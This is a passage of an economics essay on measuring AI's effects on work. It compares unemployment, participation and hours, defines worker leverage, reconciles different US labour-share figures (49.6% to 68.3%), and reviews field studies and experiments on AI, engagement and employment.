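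The unemployment rate is the most familiar of these figures, but it can fall when the job market gets worse. Suppose a town has 1,000 people in the labour force and 50 of them, or 5%, are unemployed. If 10 of the 50 give up looking, the rate drops to about 4%, although nobody has found work. People leaving the labour force may have contributed to the fall in US unemployment from 4.1% to 4.0% in November, when the labour force shrank by 178,000. However, discouragement does not explain the change well, because the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job also fell, by 547,000.

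The US labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier. Economists pointed to retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons, and both can occur without AI. Comparing people of the same age in occupations that AI affects to different degrees would better isolate AI's effect.

The number of jobs also differs from the number of workers. Employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the year before November, or about 800,000 in total, even though the labour force was shrinking. Part of the explanation may be that the jobs figure comes from a survey of employers, which counts someone who works for two employers twice, according to the notes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If AI pushed people from one full-time job into two part-time ones, the number of jobs could rise while their hours stayed the same.

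Total hours are therefore a better guide to how much human work the economy uses. In the third quarter of 2026, US businesses outside farming used 0.2% more hours than a year earlier and produced 2.3% more. Since late 2019, hours have grown by 0.4% a year and output by 2.7% a year. The economy is growing with little extra labour, but total hours are not yet falling.

High participation would not prove that people had leverage. A government could pay everyone to do work that machines already do better. Participation would then be close to its maximum, but the government would lose nothing if its employees went on strike.

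### Leverage

Researchers often use the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, to gauge leverage, but it is only an indirect sign. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the figure counts the pay of chief executives and low-wage workers alike, so higher pay at the top could hide a loss of leverage lower down. The labour share also tends to rise in recessions, as Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) shows, because output falls faster than pay. It rose sharply at the start of the pandemic, when US employers laid off millions of people.

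Bargaining coverage is the share of employees whose pay and conditions are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they belong to a union. In France, agreements cover more than nine employees in ten, although only about one in ten belongs to a union. In the United States, both figures are close to one in ten. Coverage measures legal rights, which workers can keep after losing the power that won them. If AI could do most of a factory's work, its union might keep the agreement and still have to accept whatever the company offered.

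The number of strikes is harder to interpret. Strikes may be rare because workers are too weak to win them, or because employers concede as soon as a strong union threatens one. A more direct measure would be how much output stops when people do:

leverage = 1 − (output during the stoppage ÷ normal output)

If a warehouse normally ships 1,000 parcels a day and manages 100 during a strike, its workers' leverage is 0.9. If it installs robots and then ships 700 during the next strike, their leverage falls to 0.3.

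Strikes are not a random sample, however, because unions strike where they expect to win. A union that knew the robots could ship 700 parcels might never call the second strike. The strikes that still took place would show high leverage, and researchers might conclude that nothing had changed. They could avoid this problem by studying absences that weren't tactical, such as those caused by a snowstorm or flu outbreak, and comparing how much output fell at sites with and without AI.

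The labour share affects how much governments rely on taxing workers' pay, even if workers never strike. According to Fortune (2026), if data-centre owners receive most of the gains from growth, the tax base may grow much more slowly than the economy.

### A firm that halves its staff

The three meanings can diverge widely. For example, an imaginary insurance company has 200 employees, 40 of whom (20%) are engaged. It installs an AI system to handle claims and dismisses 100 people, 10 of whom were engaged. Of the 100 who remain, 30 are engaged, so the engagement score rises to 30% although nobody's survey answers have changed.

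The company used to add $20 million a year in value, after paying its suppliers, and spent $12 million of that on staff. It now pays an AI supplier $2 million a year, which reduces the value it adds to $18 million. It also gives the remaining staff a 10% raise, which brings the pay bill to $6.6 million.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement: share of employees who are engaged | 20% | 30% |
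| Participation: number of employees | 200 | 100 |
| Leverage: labour share of the value the company adds | 60% | 37% |
| Leverage: share of claims work that stops if all staff walk out | 100% | 40% |

The company could truthfully tell shareholders that engagement had improved by half. A researcher who followed the original 200 people would find that the number engaged in their jobs at the company had fallen from 40 to 30. To stop dismissals from raising the score, researchers should survey the same people before and after the change, including those who leave.

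The last row depends on how well the AI works. If staff had to correct it every day, the remaining 100 could still stop all claims by walking out. The labour share would then be a misleading measure of their strike leverage, because it would have fallen by 23 points while their leverage as a group stayed the same and each person's share of it doubled.

### Why one labour share is 60% and another 49.6%

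Kulveit and colleagues write that the share of US gross domestic product (GDP) paid for labour has stayed "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century". In late 2026 the US Commerce Department reported that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which the share is below half. Most of the gap between the 60% and 49.6% figures comes from their different definitions, so it does not show that labour has lost 10 points of national income since the arrival of AI.

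Gross domestic income is all the income that people and businesses earn from production in a country. In theory it equals GDP, so the choice between the two hardly matters. The two figures differ mainly in how they treat income that is not clearly pay or profit. The 49.6% figure counts only what employees earn. It leaves out everything a self-employed plumber earns, although part of her income is pay for her time and the rest is a return on her van and tools. The 60% figure includes an allowance for the work of self-employed people.

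Taxes are the other main reason. Total income includes sales taxes, property taxes and customs duties, which go to neither workers nor owners. Leaving them in the denominator reduces the labour share, and a rise in tariffs would reduce it further without changing anyone's pay.

Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, calls it the "most unsatisfactory" option to leave the self-employed out of labour income, since this treats everything they earn as a return on capital. One of his preferred methods assumes that their income, and taxes on production, divide between labour and capital in the same proportion as the rest of the economy. That amounts to removing both from the denominator:

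labour share = employees' pay ÷ (total income − self-employment income − taxes on production)

*Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York, reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 50.4 cents of each dollar of gross domestic income went to employees, 6.7 cents to proprietors and partners, and 7.0 cents to taxes on production. Excluding the last two amounts leaves 86.3 cents, so the labour share is 50.4 ÷ 86.3, or about 58%. If those two amounts did not change in the third quarter, when employees received 49.6 cents, the share was about 57.5%. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent 10-point fall is therefore due to definitions.

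For the official US labour share, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the labour income of the self-employed by assuming that they earn the same per hour as employees. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this estimate exceeded their total income, which implies that their capital income was negative. The official share leaves out government, farms, non-profit organisations and households, so it covers about three-quarters of the economy. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

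DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, dispute that the labour share is at a record low. They also subtract depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, machines and software, because nobody takes it home as income. Depreciation accounts for nearly 17 cents of each dollar. Employees received 68.3% of the remainder in 2026, about the same as in the late 1940s (69%) and below the 75% of the 1970s. This calculation counts profits after corporate tax but pay before income tax, which makes the labour share look higher. Counting profits before tax would reduce the 2026 figure to about 66%, but it would reduce the earlier figures as well.

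| Measure | Whose work counts | Share of what | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Employees | All gross domestic income | 49.6% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees, plus the self-employed at employees' hourly pay | Output of businesses outside farming | 53.0% |
| Karabarbounis's method | Employees, with the self-employed assumed to divide their income in the same way | Income without self-employment income and taxes on production | About 58% |
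| DiSalvo and York | Employees | Private income after depreciation and taxes | 68.3% |

These figures are all valid, but they suit different questions. Karabarbounis prefers to include depreciation when studying production, because replacing machines uses resources. Subtracting it may be better for studying AI's effect on workers, because computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly. A boom in data centres therefore raises depreciation and can lower the gross labour share without replacing any workers.

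### The decline since the 1970s

The labour share has fallen on every measure Karabarbounis examined, so the century of stability that Kulveit and colleagues describe is doubtful. Combining six measures and several ways of estimating a trend, he found a decline of 5.4 percentage points between 1929 and 2022, or 6.9 points if the series starts in 1946. After 1946 the individual measures fell by between 4.5 and 9.3 points. The labour share fell by about 0.3 points a decade until 1970, 1.1 points a decade from then until 1995, and 2.2 points a decade from 1995 to 2022. Nearly all of this decline came before ChatGPT's public release in the last weeks of 2022.

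Part of the fall in the official series comes from how it treats the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2016) describes an alternative calculation in which this method accounts for at least a third, and possibly half, of the drop. The rest was real, and the decline is also international. The median country among 27 with data since 1980 lost 6.7 points, and Karabarbounis argues that countries as different as India and the United States are unlikely to have had unrelated reasons for their declines.

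He groups the possible causes under technology, product markets, labour markets, capital markets and globalisation, and considers technology the most plausible, while noting that this is not necessarily the majority view. His model of a firm shows why the cause matters for leverage. It can be written as:

labour share = *e* ÷ (*μ* × *θ*)

Here *e* is how much output responds to labour, so *e* = 0.66 means that 1% more labour produces 0.66% more output. The markup, *μ*, is the price of the product divided by the cost of making one more unit. The last term, *θ*, is the revenue an extra worker brings in divided by the wage.

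Suppose *e* is 0.66, *μ* is 1.1 and *θ* is 1, which gives a labour share of 60%. The share could fall to 55% because AI does some of the work and *e* drops to 0.605, because the firm has fewer competitors and raises its markup to 1.2, or because its workers' union collapses and *θ* rises to 1.09. The firm needs its workers less only in the first case. In the second it charges customers more, and in the third it pays workers less. Even *e* measures only the effect of small changes in labour on output, so a power station might produce almost as much with one engineer fewer but nothing without any.

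The recent figures fit more than one of these explanations. US corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Technology companies now earn about 30% of the profits of the large firms in the S&P 500, up from less than 20%, and they employ relatively few people. Alphabet, for example, made about six times as much profit as Walmart in 2025 with less than a tenth of the staff. AI can therefore lower the national labour share by making chip and cloud companies very profitable, even if no other company uses it to replace anyone. The economist Elise Gould mainly blames workers' lack of leverage to bid up wages. She also points out that many highly paid partners in law firms and hedge funds receive their pay as business profits, which the Commerce Department does not count as labour income.

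Estimating how much of the fall is new requires figures calculated by the same method. Karabarbounis's data give a labour share of about 62% for 2019, using the method that gives 58% for the second quarter of 2026. This fall of roughly 3.5 points in seven years is faster than the trend from 1996 to 2022, when the same measure fell by 1.8 points a decade, or about 1.2 points every seven years. The comparison is rough because the government has revised its data since 2023.

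The timing does not point clearly to AI either. DiSalvo and York find that the largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021, before the public had chatbots. On the Liberty Street Economics blog, economists at the New York Federal Reserve put the fall in the official series since the pandemic at 1.6 points and concluded that it resembled what happened in earlier recoveries. The fall came from changes within industries, with almost no contribution from growth in industries that spend little on labour. But their breakdown by industry stops in 2024, so it offers little evidence about the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

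Karabarbounis told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Hindustan Times) that AI could already be contributing to a fall in the labour share even if it has not eliminated many jobs. AI can do some of the tasks of highly paid people, so a computer science graduate might still find work but at a lower salary. In that case participation would not change, but the labour share would fall.

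### Experiments and field studies

Studies of AI and motivation have found both positive and negative effects. In four online experiments that Wu, Liu and colleagues published in 2025, more than 3,500 people did a work task such as writing an email, some with ChatGPT and some without, and then a different task on their own. Those who had used ChatGPT did the first task better, but when they moved on to the second, their interest in the work fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%.

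The drop came when people lost the tool, so the experiments are less informative about people who use AI all day. They may be a fairly good model of employees who alternate between tasks with and without AI. But each experiment was short and the participants had no career at stake, whereas the Utrecht scale measures how people usually feel about their job.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. During a one-day workshop, people developed product ideas either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Those with AI reported more excitement, energy and enthusiasm, which is close to what the Utrecht scale calls vigour. Compared with people working alone without AI, people working alone with it produced ideas that were 0.37 standard deviations better, and pairs without it produced ideas that were 0.24 better. One person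 with AI could therefore do about as well as two without. An engagement survey would measure the improvement in mood but miss this second result, which may be bad news for employees.

In a larger, six-month trial of ordinary office work, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of 7,137 employees at 66 large firms an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the trial, the people who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the number or mix of tasks. If people spent the saved time on work they cared about, their involvement may have risen, but hours on email cannot show whether it did.

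Ranganathan and Ye (2026) reported nearly the opposite after following a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. People who adopted AI worked faster, took on tasks colleagues used to do, and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. The study had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the trial at 66 firms, but it covered newer tools and a workplace where people could change their jobs around them. It also points to a problem with the Utrecht scale, because someone who works through lunch when the AI keeps offering a next step might score high on absorption while heading toward exhaustion.

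Findings on employment also conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly change, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

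Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, up to the middle of 2025. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Higher interest rates or a correction after the technology industry's hiring boom could explain part of the pattern, although the researchers still found it when they left out technology firms.

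An average over all ages, like the main Danish result, can hide a change that affects only new recruits. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation. If their employment fell by 13% and nobody else's changed, total employment would fall by about 1%, which is near the limit of what most studies can detect.

The American study found that employment had changed much more than pay, whereas Karabarbounis gives the example of a graduate who finds a job at a lower salary. Both changes would reduce the labour share, but a study of participation alone would miss the graduate's lower salary, and a study of wages alone would miss the people nobody hired.
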